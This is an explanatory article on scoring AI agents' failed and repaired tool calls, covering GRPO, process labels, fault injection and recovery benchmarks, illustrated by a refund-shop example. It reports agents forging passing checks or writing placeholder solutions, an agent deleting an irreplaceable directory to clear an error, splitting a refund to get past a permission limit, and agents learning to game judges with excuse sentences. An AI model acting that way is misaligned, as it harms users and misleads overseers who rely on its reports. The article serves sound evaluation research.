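# How to score a failed tool call that an AI agent later fixes

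## Tool calls, traces and how an agent is scored

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software. It searches the web, queries a database, runs code or changes a customer's booking, and reads each result before continuing. Many of these requests fail because the agent leaves out an argument, the code raises an exception or the server takes too long. Often the agent then reads the error message, corrects the request and finishes the task. Developers train and grade agents by giving these attempts numerical scores, so they have to decide how much a failed request should count when the agent later fixes it.

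### Tool calls

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* defines a tool as a piece of functionality that the developer tells the model it can use; one of the guide's examples is issuing a refund. The developer gives each tool a name, a short description and a list of the arguments it takes. A tool call is the model's request to use a tool. The model writes the request as text, giving the tool's name and a value for each argument, for instance `{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1043"}}`. The developer's program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which either makes another call or answers the user.

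The result of a tool call may be an error. Anthropic's documentation for the Claude models, *Handle tool calls*, has the developer return the tool's output with an optional error flag and a message, such as a note that a required location is missing. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model that writes and runs Python. When their system executes a call, it can return the program's output, a success with nothing printed, an error message with the log of where the code broke, or a timeout. If the call is too malformed to parse, the model gets a message saying so instead.

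Checking the form of a call in advance removes only some of these failures. For example, OpenAI offers a strict mode that requires the arguments of every call to match their declared types. This can guarantee that an order number is a string, but not that the order exists.

What an agent can do after a failed call depends on whether it sees the error. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, separates faults in the structure of a request from "tool execution errors", such as a date in the wrong format. Models are less likely to be able to fix structural faults, but applications should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can adjust the arguments and retry. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, the proposal that put all bad arguments into this category, describes a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in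 the past. In its example, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, would typically send a date in 2024, receive no explanation and repeat the same request three times. Agents tend to do better when the message reaches the model. According to Anthropic, Claude retries an invalid call two or three times with corrections before it apologises to the user.

### Traces

A trace, or trajectory, is the full record of one attempt at a task: the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey, write it as a sequence of pairs that ends in an answer:

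(a₀, f₀), (a₁, f₁), …, Finish(y)

Each *a* is an action (a tool plus its arguments), each *f* is the feedback from that action (data, plain text or an error code), and *y* is the final answer. The number of steps varies between attempts. Traces in deployed systems can be messier, with nested steps and work that one agent delegates to another, so *Annotrace*, a tool for labelling traces by hand, first converts them to a common format (*Annotrace* (2026)). But every scoring problem also arises in the flat sequence.

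Suppose a shop runs an agent with two tools. One looks up an order by its number, and the other refunds an amount on an order. A customer asks for a refund on order A-1043, which cost her 40 dollars. Here are five attempts.

1. Clean. The agent looks up A-1043 and refunds 40 dollars. Two calls, no errors.
2. Repaired. The agent looks up 1043, without the prefix. The error message gives the right format: a letter, a hyphen, four digits. The agent looks up A-1043 and refunds 40 dollars. Three calls, one error.
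3. Guessing. The agent looks up D-1043, C-1043 and B-1043, none of which appears in the customer's message, and each lookup fails. A-1043 works, and the agent refunds 40 dollars. Five calls, three errors.
4. Stuck. The agent looks up 1043, gets the message about the format, sends exactly the same call twice more and gives up. Three calls, three errors.
5. Repaired, then failed. The agent makes the same slip as in trace 2 and fixes it in the same way, then refunds 400 dollars. Three calls, one error, because the refund goes through without complaint.

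Most shop managers would rank the clean trace first and the repaired one close behind. The trace where the agent guessed should worry them, because B-1043 could easily have been someone else's order. The stuck agent only wasted the customer's time, but the agent in trace 5 cost the shop 360 dollars, even though it handled the error message well.

### Scoring the result and scoring the steps

An outcome reward depends only on how the attempt ended. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of reward in a simulated shop, where a second language model plays the customer and tools return error text when, for example, a payment method does not exist. At the end of the conversation, a program checks whether the shop's database matches the one state that correct handling would have produced, and whether the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. Each check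 gives 0 or 1, and the reward is their product. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle. The agent earns 1 if the only change to the database is the return of that bottle, on the right order and with the refund to the right card, and if its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

Looking up an order changes nothing in the database, so failed lookups have no effect on this reward, however many there are. This is partly deliberate, because customers phrase things differently, many conversations lead to the same correct end state, and the program can recognise that state without a human judge. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking how well automatic evaluators grade agents, takes 115 retail tasks from the benchmark and describes the grading as objective for the same reason. The drawback is that the score misses some mistakes. Yao and colleagues concede that a reward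 of 1 may not be sufficient for a successful episode, because the agent might have issued the return without the explicit confirmation that shop policy requires.

Each action gets its own step score, or process score. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that act as judges, uses three labels: +1 for a step that is correct and clearly advances the task, 0 for a reasonable step that achieves little, and −1 for a wrong one. Spotting an earlier error and taking suitable corrective action counts as +1. Later steps that depend on a mistake also get −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated.

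Under these rules, the three calls would plausibly get −1, +1 and +1 in the repaired trace, and −1 each in the stuck trace. In trace 5 the refund gets −1 even though the tool accepted it, provided the judge knows what the customer paid. The guessing trace is harder to score, because one annotator might treat the failed lookups as exploration and give them 0, while another might call them fabrication and give −1. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that automatic graders agreed with human labels less well on process than on outcome in all three settings it examined, and attributes this to process being more subjective to judge. So step scores hold more information than outcome scores but are less reliable.

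### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

Reinforcement learning uses such scores to change a model's behaviour. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token at random, with some more probable than others, so several attempts at one task produce different traces. A scorer gives each trace a reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make the tokens in well-rewarded traces more probable and those in badly rewarded traces less probable. The process then repeats with new attempts. The model does not need to be shown a correct solution, and anything it learns about tool errors at this stage comes from the reward.

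A reward of 1 means little in isolation, since on an easy task every attempt earns it. Training methods therefore work with the advantage, which is how much better a trace did than some baseline. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of comparable size to estimate that baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, drops the second model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report that introduced it, instead samples a group of attempts at the same question (64 in its experiments) and uses their average reward. For a group of G traces with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of trace i is

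Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. With an outcome reward, every token in the trace receives this one number. Shang and colleagues use the formula with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), another project on mathematics with tools, applies the same formula to rewards from a rule-based checker.

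If the five refund attempts form one group, and each earns a reward of 1 when the customer got the right refund and 0 otherwise, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.6. Three traces are 0.4 above the mean and two are 0.6 below it, so the average squared distance is (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 5 = 0.24. Its square root, 0.49, is the standard deviation. Dividing each trace's distance from the mean by 0.49 gives an advantage of about 0.82 for each success and −1.22 for each failure.

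| Trace | Calls | Errors | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean | 2 | 0 | 1 | +0.82 |
| 2. Repaired | 3 | 1 | 1 | +0.82 |
| 3. Guessing | 5 | 3 | 1 | +0.82 |
| 4. Stuck | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 5. Repaired, then failed | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1.22 |

*OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations differ in how they compute the standard deviation. Dividing by four instead of five would give +0.73 and −1.10, but GRPO would still give the clean, repaired and guessing traces one score and the two failures a lower one.

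Because every token in a trace gets the same advantage, this update makes the three invented order numbers in the guessing trace more probable, with the same advantage as the correct refund. It also makes the sound repair in trace 5 less probable, along with the wrong amount that made the attempt fail. Some of this averages out over many groups. If agents that repair their calls succeed more often than agents that repeat them, repairs will get positive advantages more often. But averaging corrects only for errors that lower the chance of success, and a failed lookup that only adds an extra call hardly lowers it.

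The advantages also depend on how many attempts in the group succeed. If all five had succeeded, whether cleanly or by guessing, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero, so the agent would learn nothing from the group, not even to prefer the clean attempts. Lopsided groups have the opposite problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. With four successes and one failure, the failure gets an advantage of −2.0 and each success gets +0.5.

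GRPO can also use step scores. In the version *DeepSeekMath* describes, a model scores each step, the program normalises all the step scores in the group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. The tokens of a failed call therefore also receive credit for the agent's later steps, including any repair.

### The dilemma

Subtracting something for every failed call would score the clean trace above the repaired one and the guessing trace below both. But an agent can reduce its failed calls by making fewer calls as well as by making better ones, and an agent that answers from memory, or tells the customer to ring the shop, has no failed calls at all. Early in training, when most of its calls are bad, making fewer is probably easier to learn. Shang and colleagues kept error penalties out of their reward partly for a similar reason, which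 is that penalties can hinder exploration while the model's reasoning is still developing.

If the scorer ignores errors, on the other hand, an agent that succeeds by careless trial and error scores as well as one that reads the error message. Shang and colleagues object to this too, arguing that a model trained only on outcomes comes to treat tool errors as acceptable. In their own runs, failed calls persisted in traces that reached the correct answer.

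Xu and colleagues give a general form for the trade-off, in which training maximises the expected value of

task reward − λ × cost of the trace

where λ is zero or more and sets the price of whatever the developer counts as a cost. Let the cost be the number of failed calls. Then λ = 0 ignores errors, and raising λ penalises them more heavily. Finding a good λ would not settle the matter, however. The guessing and stuck traces contain three failed calls each, so they lose the same 3λ, although one agent tried something different each time and the other did not. An agent that slips once and repairs the call pays λ, exactly what it would have paid had it slipped once and given up.

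## What counts as a failed call, and whose fault it is

An error penalty subtracts the same amount for every failed call, even though calls fail for different reasons. The agent may leave the letter off an order number, or the shop's server may be restarting when the lookup arrives. Training can prevent only the first of these failures, by teaching the agent to copy order numbers correctly.

### Kinds of failure

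A scorer is likely to meet the following failures, shown here with examples from the refund shop.

| Failure | Example | What the trace contains | Could the agent have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unparseable call | The agent leaves out a bracket, so the program cannot read the request | The broken text, usually with a parse error | Yes, since its instructions include the format |
| Wrong tool name | The agent calls `find_order`, which does not exist | The name, which a program can check against the list of tools | Yes |
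| Bad argument | The agent looks up 1043 instead of A-1043 | The argument, usually with a message about it | Only if it had the right value or format |
| Runtime exception | The lookup tool crashes halfway | An error log, or only a note that the call failed | Yes if the bug is in the agent's own code or input, no if it is in the tool |
| Timeout | The refund tool does not reply in time | A notice without a result | Rarely, unless it asked for too much at once |
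| Rate limit or outage | The payment service turns requests away for a minute, or is down | An error, sometimes with a waiting time | Usually not the first time |
| Refused permission | Refunds above 100 dollars need a manager | A refusal | Only if its instructions included the rule |
| Silent error | The agent refunds 400 dollars instead of 40 | A normal result | Often, by checking against what it already knew |

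The software between the agent and the tool determines how much of this reaches the trace. The proposal on input validation in the Model Context Protocol classifies structural faults, including unknown tools and server errors, as protocol errors. It classifies bad arguments, failures of an outside service and breaches of business rules as tool execution errors. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for TypeScript developers, the model never sees a protocol error. An agent that calls a nonexistent tool may therefore get no explanation, and a judge who reads only the agent's conversation will not find one either.

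Crashes are almost as opaque. The Model Context Protocol's guide for Python developers, *Handling errors*, explains that the model receives only a message that the call failed, while the details go to the server's log. The scorer needs that log as well as the trace to find out whether a bad argument or a bug in the tool caused the crash.

A tool call can time out even though it worked. For example, the refund tool may pay the customer but fail to reply in time. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026), a study of training agents with unreliable tools, calls this fault a timeout after commit. An agent that tries again may pay the customer twice. An error count would count the first refund against the agent, even though it worked, and miss the duplicate because it goes through normally.

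Permission refusals have a similar problem. If the agent's instructions did not mention the 100-dollar limit, the refusal is how it learns the rule. If the agent then splits a 400-dollar refund into four 100-dollar refunds, that is much worse than making the refused call, but it may produce no error.

Silent errors are the hardest to find because nothing in the trace marks where they happened. Some come from the agent, which can write code that runs without raising an error but computes the wrong answer. Others come from the tool, such as when a lookup returns an old copy of an order. The agent can catch a tool's silent error only if something else it has read contradicts the result.

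### What a retry can cure

Whether the agent should repeat a failed call depends on the kind of fault. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a test of how agents cope with unreliable services, sorts faults by whether a retry can succeed. A retry can succeed after a brief timeout, a dropped connection or a soft rate limit, which is just a signal to send fewer requests, but not after a hard rate limit, which Gupta compares to a suspended account. A retry can also fix some faults in the returned data, a group that contains truncated responses, changed data formats, out-of-date records and empty results, but not others.

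This helps separate sensible retries from blind ones. After a dropped connection, the call doesn't need to change, so the agent is right to send it again. In the stuck trace, the error message specified a different format, but the agent ignored it twice.

But a scorer cannot use Gupta's table to assign blame, because it lists only infrastructure faults. It has no entry for a bad argument or a tool that the agent made up. An error count would also miss some of the faults that Gupta injects. The program returns an error message when a retry could help, but for faults that a retry cannot fix, it runs the tool and alters the response without notice, so the trace shows no error.

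The results that go with the table are thin. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, on 20 synthetic tasks with two runs per setting. Agents completed 98.75% of tasks when the only faults were timeouts and 93.75% when they were rate limits, and Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage. That gap is four attempts out of 80 for each type of fault. Gupta also saw agents abandon tasks after a rate limit when they could have retried, which makes the conclusion plausible.

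Newer models seem to handle such faults well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while injecting service, authentication and tool-calling faults with a probability of 0.2. It divided each model's success rate with faults by its success rate without them, capping the result at 1, and most models scored close to 1. The paper notes that its tests cover only some of the disturbances that agents meet in practice. Because the ratio depends on finished tasks, an agent that meets five faults and works around them all keeps its full score, whereas an error penalty on the same trace would count all five against it.

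### Carelessness, bad luck and probes

Suppose the lookup tool returns "order not found" whenever anything goes wrong. The agent may have been careless and not followed the format in the documentation. It may have been unlucky, because the database was down and the same call would have worked a minute later. Or it may have been probing, because the documentation did not give the format and trying a number was the easiest way to learn it.

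A scorer can separate these cases by asking whether the same call would have worked with the service running normally. If so, the failure was bad luck. Otherwise, the agent was careless if it had enough information to send a better call, and at most probing if it didn't. The error message alone isn't enough to judge either point, so the scorer also needs the tool's documentation and some record of the server's state.

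The agent's own account of its intentions is a poor basis for excusing a failed call. An agent can easily write, before any call, that it is testing the format. If a judge excused every failed call that came with such a sentence, training would teach the agent to add the sentence to its careless calls too.

In trace 2, the agent looks up 1043, reads the error and then looks up A-1043. Who is to blame for the failed call depends largely on the documentation. If the tool's description specifies that order numbers consist of a letter, a hyphen and four digits, the first call was careless, because the agent had the format and the customer's message contained the full number.

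If the description does not mention the format, the case is less clear. Let p be the probability, given everything the agent has read, that the shop stores order numbers without the letter. Looking up 1043 first fails with probability 1 − p, and looking up A-1043 first fails with probability p. Since the customer wrote A-1043, p is probably small, and copying her number would have been the better guess. The agent chose poorly, but this mistake is more excusable than ignoring the documentation.

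Now suppose the agent had already seen several of the shop's orders in this conversation, all listed by bare number. Then p might be 0.9, and 1043 would be the right first guess even though it fails. The failed lookup does no harm and returns the correct format. Penalising it would encourage the agent to ask the customer about something it could have checked in a second. A neutral step label of 0 would suit this call better than −1.

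A probe also has to be harmless, or at least less harmful than other ways of getting the information. A lookup usually qualifies. A $400 refund sent to find out whether the shop has a limit does not, even if the documentation doesn't mention limits. The guesses in trace 3 don't qualify either, because they risked opening a stranger's order when the agent already had the right number.

Blame can shift during a trace, because the agent learns from each error. In the stuck trace, the first call might have been a fair probe, but the agent had the format by the second. Similarly, the first rate-limit refusal may be bad luck, but if it comes with an instruction to wait 30 seconds, any call the agent sends before then is careless.

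### Luck in group comparisons

GRPO makes bad luck a bigger problem because it compares attempts that may have met different faults. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the refund. In all eight it sends the right calls and the customer gets her 40 dollars, but in one the connection drops during the lookup and the agent has to repeat it. An outcome-only reward gives all eight the same score, so the comparison doesn't change the model. With an error penalty of 0.1, seven attempts earn 1 and the unlucky one earns 0.9.

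After normalisation, the unlucky attempt has an advantage of about −2.47 and the others have +0.35 each (using a variance that divides by seven instead of eight). Sakib gives the same two figures for a group in which a faulty grader marks one of eight correct attempts as a complete failure. The small penalty lowers the advantage as much as losing the entire reward would, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the penalty. Training then makes the sensible retry less likely.

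Averaging over many groups does not remove this problem entirely, because an agent that makes more calls also runs into more faults. If every call has a 25% chance of failing, an attempt with two calls has 0.5 faults on average, and an attempt with three calls has 0.75. An agent that checks the price of an order before refunding it would therefore receive a larger penalty on average for making the extra call.

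Outcome-only rewards are exposed to luck too, since an outage can make a task impossible. Sakib measured how much this matters and tested a way to reduce it. The agent is a model with 2 billion parameters that works in a simulated back office, with thirteen tools for jobs such as finding customers, cancelling orders and issuing refunds. The reward, as in τ-bench, depends on the final state of the records. During training, each eligible call has a 25% chance of meeting a fault from this mixture:

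| Fault | Weight | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Transient failure | 45% | The call returns an error, and a retry may work |
| Rate limit | 15% | Every call fails until the agent has waited long enough |
| Outage | 10% | The same request fails for the rest of the attempt |
| Stale read | 15% | The tool may return data from before the last change |
| Truncation | 15% | The tool cuts off a list, and the agent has to request the rest |

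Sakib adjusts the weights for each tool because a refund, for example, cannot return stale data. About three quarters of attempts encounter at least one fault. Stale reads and truncated lists produce no error message, so counting error messages would miss them.

The mixture also shows why a retry can be hard to judge. Suppose a refund fails with an error that could mean either a transient failure or an outage. With these weights, the chance of an outage is about 18%, so retrying once is good judgement. If the retry fails in the same way, the chance rises to about 60%. An agent that keeps retrying after that is wasting calls, even though it didn't cause the outage.

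Sakib compared two ways of assigning faults to the eight attempts in a group. In the independent design, each attempt draws its own faults. In the paired design, all eight share one set, so if the first try at cancelling a particular order fails transiently in one attempt, it also does in every other attempt that makes the same request. Rewording the request does not change the result. Each attempt is as likely to meet a given fault as in the independent design, and the faults still vary from group to group.

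To measure the effect of luck, Sakib took 16 tasks, drew eight sets of faults for each and had the agent attempt the task eight times under every set. The variance of the reward then splits into a part that comes from differences between the sets of faults, V_faults, and the remainder, V_rest. The luck share is

luck share = V_faults / (V_faults + V_rest)

The share of reward variance due to tool faults was between 0.33 and 0.38 before training. It was between 0.44 and 0.53 after training with tool faults, perhaps because the agent made fewer mistakes of its own. The difference between the rewards of two attempts has a variance of 2(V_faults + V_rest) if the faults are independent and 2V_rest if they are paired. Pairing therefore removes about a third of the variance at the start of training and about half at the end. The remaining variance reflects more than skill, since it includes cases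 where the agent copes with a fault in one attempt but not in another.

Cleaner comparisons led to a modest and uncertain gain in learning. Sakib trained three agents under each design, with 19,200 attempts per agent. On a final test with the same rate of faults, agents from the paired design completed 66.8% of tasks and agents from the independent design 61.8%. Pairing was ahead in all three comparisons, by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. But Sakib's preregistered criterion required pairing to raise the average success rate during training by at least 3 points and to be ahead on that measure in every comparison. The mean gain was 3.7 points, but pairing was slightly behind in one comparison, so the result did not meet the criterion.

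A second experiment did not change the tools but had the grader wrongly fail 10% of correct attempts. Among groups in which all eight attempts were correct, rewards differed within 56% of the independent groups and none of the paired groups. But pairing raised average success during training by only 0.3 points, which again did not meet the criterion.

One possible reason is that pairing leaves many groups with nothing to compare. A bad set of faults can make all eight attempts fail, and a mild one can let them all succeed. Under tool faults, 52 to 54% of paired groups had identical rewards, compared with about 13% of independent groups.

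Sakib's luck share comes from one small model in one simulator, and Sakib calibrated the faults so that luck would matter, so it should not be read as an estimate for agents in ordinary use. In an early version of the simulator, which had several defects, the luck share was only 0.03. The experiment gives stronger evidence that luck can distort comparisons than that pairing is the remedy. Pairing also requires control over the faults, which a developer does not have with a live payment service. It would not fully fix an error penalty either, because attempts with more calls would still encounter more faults.

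### Failures injected during training

Tool faults during training can also leave an agent worse at its task once the tools are working again. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips using tools that search for flights, restaurants and accommodation. During training, each call had a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. They varied this chance between 0 and 10%, then tested the agents without faults.

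The final success rate changed little at failure rates up to 5%. At 10%, learning was slower and less stable, and test performance fell clearly on every measure. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agent completed too few good plans during training to earn useful rewards. Faults add up quickly in long tasks. The example traces their models first learned from averaged about nine calls. Over nine calls, the chance of at least one fault is 37% at a failure rate of 5% and 61% at 10%.

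Wu and colleagues subtracted nothing from the reward for the injected failures, which could lower it only by spoiling the plan. They set the reward to 0 for format errors, which the agent can avoid. So the damage at 10% came from bad luck alone, and a penalty for each failed call would have added to it.

Sakib's agents trained with a much higher fault rate but lost less performance. On a test without faults, they completed 87.8% of tasks after paired training and 86.5% after independent training, compared with 89.9% for agents trained without faults. On the test with faults, the agents from fault-free training completed only 56.4%, so the others appear to have learned something about repair from practicing with faults.

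The kind of fault may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Many of Sakib's faults clear after a retry, and the agent has a tool for waiting out rate limits. The message in Wu and colleagues' experiment reads like a permanent outage, although the next call would probably have worked. If an agent believed the message, it might stop searching for flights and plan a trip without them. But the tasks, models and rewards also differ, and neither study tested this explanation.

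### Counting only the agent's own errors

A raw error count reflects both the agent's quality and the servers' reliability. If the servers fail on 25% of calls, an agent that makes both calls in the clean trace perfectly would still avoid errors only 56% of the time. The count measures the agent's quality only after the scorer removes faults outside the agent's control.

The cause of a failed call is fairly easy to identify in a simulator, since the program that injects the faults can record them. With live services, the scorer has to infer the cause. A server error is usually the service's fault, and an invalid argument error is usually the agent's. The scorer can also repeat a failed lookup later, and if the identical call now works, the failure probably wasn't the agent's fault. Refunds and other calls that change records are too risky to repeat. Developers who compare agents in a simulator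 can give each agent the same faults, as Sakib did in the final tests.

Suppose the refund shop documents its order format, and the connection drops during the lookup in the clean trace. The agent repeats the lookup and issues the refund. A raw count gives the clean and repaired traces one error each. Once the scorer removes the dropped connection, the clean trace has no errors and the repaired trace still has one. But trace 5, in which the agent refunded 400 dollars, also has one error, so even the corrected count gives it the same score as the repaired trace, which ended well.

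## What counts as a recovery, and whether judges can recognise it

Whether the agent in trace 5 recovered from its failed lookup depends on the definition of recovery. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, count a recovery only when an agent solves the task after making a mistake. By that definition, trace 5 contains no recovery, because the refund was wrong. The definition is reasonable for measuring whether an attempt succeeded despite its first mistake, but a scorer judging one failed lookup needs a definition that doesn't depend on what the agent later did with the refund.

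### The parts of a recovery

An agent recovers from a failed call if it

1. notices that the call failed,
2. makes the change that the error calls for,
3. gets what the call was for, and
4. leaves no unwanted effect behind.

In the repaired trace, the agent reads the message, adds the missing prefix and gets the order. Looking up an order doesn't change the shop's records. The change in part 2 depends on the kind of failure, and after a dropped connection it may be only a short wait.

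Some researchers already score these parts separately. *VABench* (2026), a test for agents that handle physical objects, gives an agent credit for noticing an error once it stops treating the last action as a success. It gives separate credit for changing approach before trying again, even if the new attempt doesn't complete the task. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which compares people and language models on puzzle games, counts a change as a correction only if it addresses the belief, plan or action that was mistaken.

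The parts of a recovery need separate scores because agents often manage one without another. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 attempts at long tasks in programming, computer use and science. The programming agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Agents operating a computer usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback: a failing test catches an error the agent missed, and a passing test confirms the fix. Their figures for noticing come from language models that read the agent's reasoning, so an agent that spots an error without mentioning it may count as having missed it. The agent's next action is often better evidence of whether it noticed.

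### Lucky retries, lucky guesses, workarounds and giving up

Suppose the stuck agent's second lookup of 1043 had worked because the shop had just updated the tool to accept numbers without a letter. The agent would have found the order only by luck, since it ignored the message about the format. A scorer that looks for a failed call followed by a successful one would count this blind retry as a recovery, along with the sensible retry after a dropped connection. The calls look the same in both cases, and only the error message differs.

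The guessing trace is harder to classify. The agent notices each failure, changes the order number and eventually gets the order. But it tries D, C, B and then A, so it may have been counting backwards through the alphabet. In a simulator, the scorer can test this by changing the customer's order number to H-1043 and running the attempt again. An agent that went back to her message would still find the order, but one counting down from D would not. With only a recorded trace, the scorer has to rely on weaker signs, such as how many wrong values the agent tried while the right one was in the conversation.

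A workaround gets the same result by another route. If the lookup tool is down, the agent might find the order in a list of the customer's recent purchases. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) count this as a recovery in *When Tools Fail*, and it may be the only kind available when a tool stays broken. It meets all four parts if the substitute really provides the same thing. The scorer has to verify this, because some of the agents Rahman and colleagues studied wrote placeholder solutions or forged a passing check.

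Zhu and colleagues also count an agent as having recovered when it sensibly abandons a task that no available tool can complete. Giving up is right in that case, but it fails part 3, so it is better to score it separately. Otherwise an agent earns the same credit for explaining that a call can't be fixed as for fixing one. The scorer also has to know whether the task was really impossible. The stuck agent, for example, was wrong to give up because it had the correct format available.

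Mixing these cases makes a recovery rate hard to interpret, because the rate depends heavily on how many of the faults a simple retry can clear. Zhu and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 400 tasks with different kinds of fault, and warned them that tools might fail. When the tool returned an error message, the models recovered from 81% of temporary faults, where repeating the call was enough, but only 38% of permanent faults, where they had to find another route or stop. When the tool returned wrong data without an error, the recovery rate was 54 percentage points lower for temporary faults and 21 points lower for permanent ones.

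Zhu and colleagues also measure how efficiently an agent recovers. For a task that ends in success, counting from the first error,

recovery cost = 1 − (fewest calls needed / calls made)

and for a task that fails, the cost is 1. In the repaired trace, the agent needs two more calls after the error and makes two, so the cost is 0. The guessing agent makes four and has a cost of 0.5. Trace 5 gets a cost of 1, the same as the stuck trace, because the wrong refund outweighs a perfect repair. Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *I-PTC*, look for a related kind of waste. Their benchmark includes 70 tasks with injected failures, which test whether an agent can continue without needlessly repeating earlier work.

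### When the call worked but the reply got lost

Part 4 matters when, for example, a refund call times out after the tool has already paid. If the agent sends the refund again and gets a confirmation, it has noticed a problem, made a sensible-looking retry and got the result it wanted, but the customer has been refunded twice. A scorer that reads only the calls and replies would probably record a recovery.

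*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists three things the software running an agent can do when it doesn't know whether a call worked: send it again, treat it as done or undo it. Each can go wrong if the software can't find out what happened. The paper therefore calls this "a verification problem before it is a recovery problem".

The usual protection against paying twice is idempotency, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. The agent's software attaches the same key to both refund requests, and the payment service ignores the second because it has already processed a request with that key. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the limits of this protection.

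Xu collected 96 responses from language models to 24 constructed cases. In each response, a model proposed adding an alert, updating a ticket or moving a case from one state to another. Xu then replayed the same proposals under ten kinds of fault, with 7,513 trials on Windows and as many on Linux. A separate record at the receiving end counted the actions that actually happened. The full system logs each action before sending it, uses keys and, after a fault, checks with the receiving service whether the action went through. Three simpler systems do none of this, and another version has the log and the keys but doesn't check after a fault.

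When the service carried out an action but its reply got lost or arrived late, the results on Linux were as follows.

| System | Action happened more than once | Outcome stayed unknown | Eventually completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler systems | 66 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Log and keys, no check afterwards | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Full system | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

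Xu designed this comparison after seeing the main results. In the main experiment, which covered crashes and repeated requests, each simpler system duplicated the action in 117 of 200 trials, while the full system never duplicated it.

The keys prevented duplicates, but they didn't show whether the action had happened. A refund agent with keys but no way to check would not pay a customer twice, but it couldn't tell her whether she had been paid. To recover completely, the agent or its software has to check, for example by looking for the refund on the order. That adds a call to the trace, so a scorer that penalises longer traces would mark down the safest response.

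The simpler systems duplicated every alert and every ticket update, but never a change of state, because the service checked the current state and rejected the second request. A refund tool that marks an order as refunded would protect the shop in the same way. The trace would show the rejection as an error, but it would show a duplicate payment as a success.

Xu's study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its code and trial records are not public. The 7,513 trials reuse 24 cases, so they are far from independent, and the simpler systems were designed without any means of recovery. Xu replayed proposals the models had already made, so the models never saw the faults. The results therefore apply to the software around an agent and do not show whether the agent itself would check the order before retrying.

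Repairs can do other kinds of damage. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it found. This cleared the error, and the agent finished its task, which the benchmark scored as solved, but the directory held the only copy of an experiment that had run for weeks. Their safety audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, of which 75% were irreversible, and a keyword search missed 77% of them. A judge who checks only whether the failed command eventually worked would also miss them.

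### Recovering without succeeding

An agent can also repair its calls without completing more tasks. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *ToolMisuseBench*, tested three simple scripted agents on 1,000 simulated tasks involving records, searches, files and scheduling. The first agent followed fixed rules, the second also repaired common argument errors, and the third added a light check for policy violations. The faults in these tasks included timeouts and changes to the format a tool expects.

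| | Basic agent | Each repairing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered from timeouts | 0% | 50.2% |
| Succeeded on tasks with timeouts | 49.9% | 50.2% |
| Recovered from format changes | 0% | 49.7% |
| Succeeded on tasks with format changes | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| Succeeded on all tasks | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The repairing agents recovered from about half of these faults, but their success rates hardly changed. They also made slightly more calls per task (3.25 compared with 2.95). No agent completed any of the tasks with rate limits or permission problems, which held the overall rate at 25%.

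But this can't explain why repair made no difference on the other tasks. Sigdel and Baral don't give a formula for recovery or explain how the basic agent finished half of the timeout tasks without recovering from any timeouts. Perhaps it could meet the success criteria without the result of the failed call. The comparison is weak evidence about language models, which can respond to errors in ways that a script can't. Still, it shows that a recovery rate can rise from zero to a half with no benefit to the user.

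### Labels for every step

*AgentProcessBench* gives +1 for correcting an earlier error. A reasonable call that fails for an unavoidable external reason, such as a 404 error from a valid web address, gets 0. Repeating a failed action without a real change gets −1.

Under the instructions for models acting as judges, they must also judge each step on what the agent knew at the time. An agent can end the run of −1s on dependent steps without admitting its mistake, provided that its next step no longer relies on the mistake. The following table applies these rules to the calls in the five refund traces, but leaves out the agent's messages to the customer, which the benchmark also labels.

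| Trace | Tool's description gives the order format | It doesn't, and the first guess was reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean | +1, +1 | +1, +1 |
| 2. Repaired | −1, +1, +1 | 0, +1, +1 |
| 3. Guessing | −1, −1, −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1, +1, +1 |
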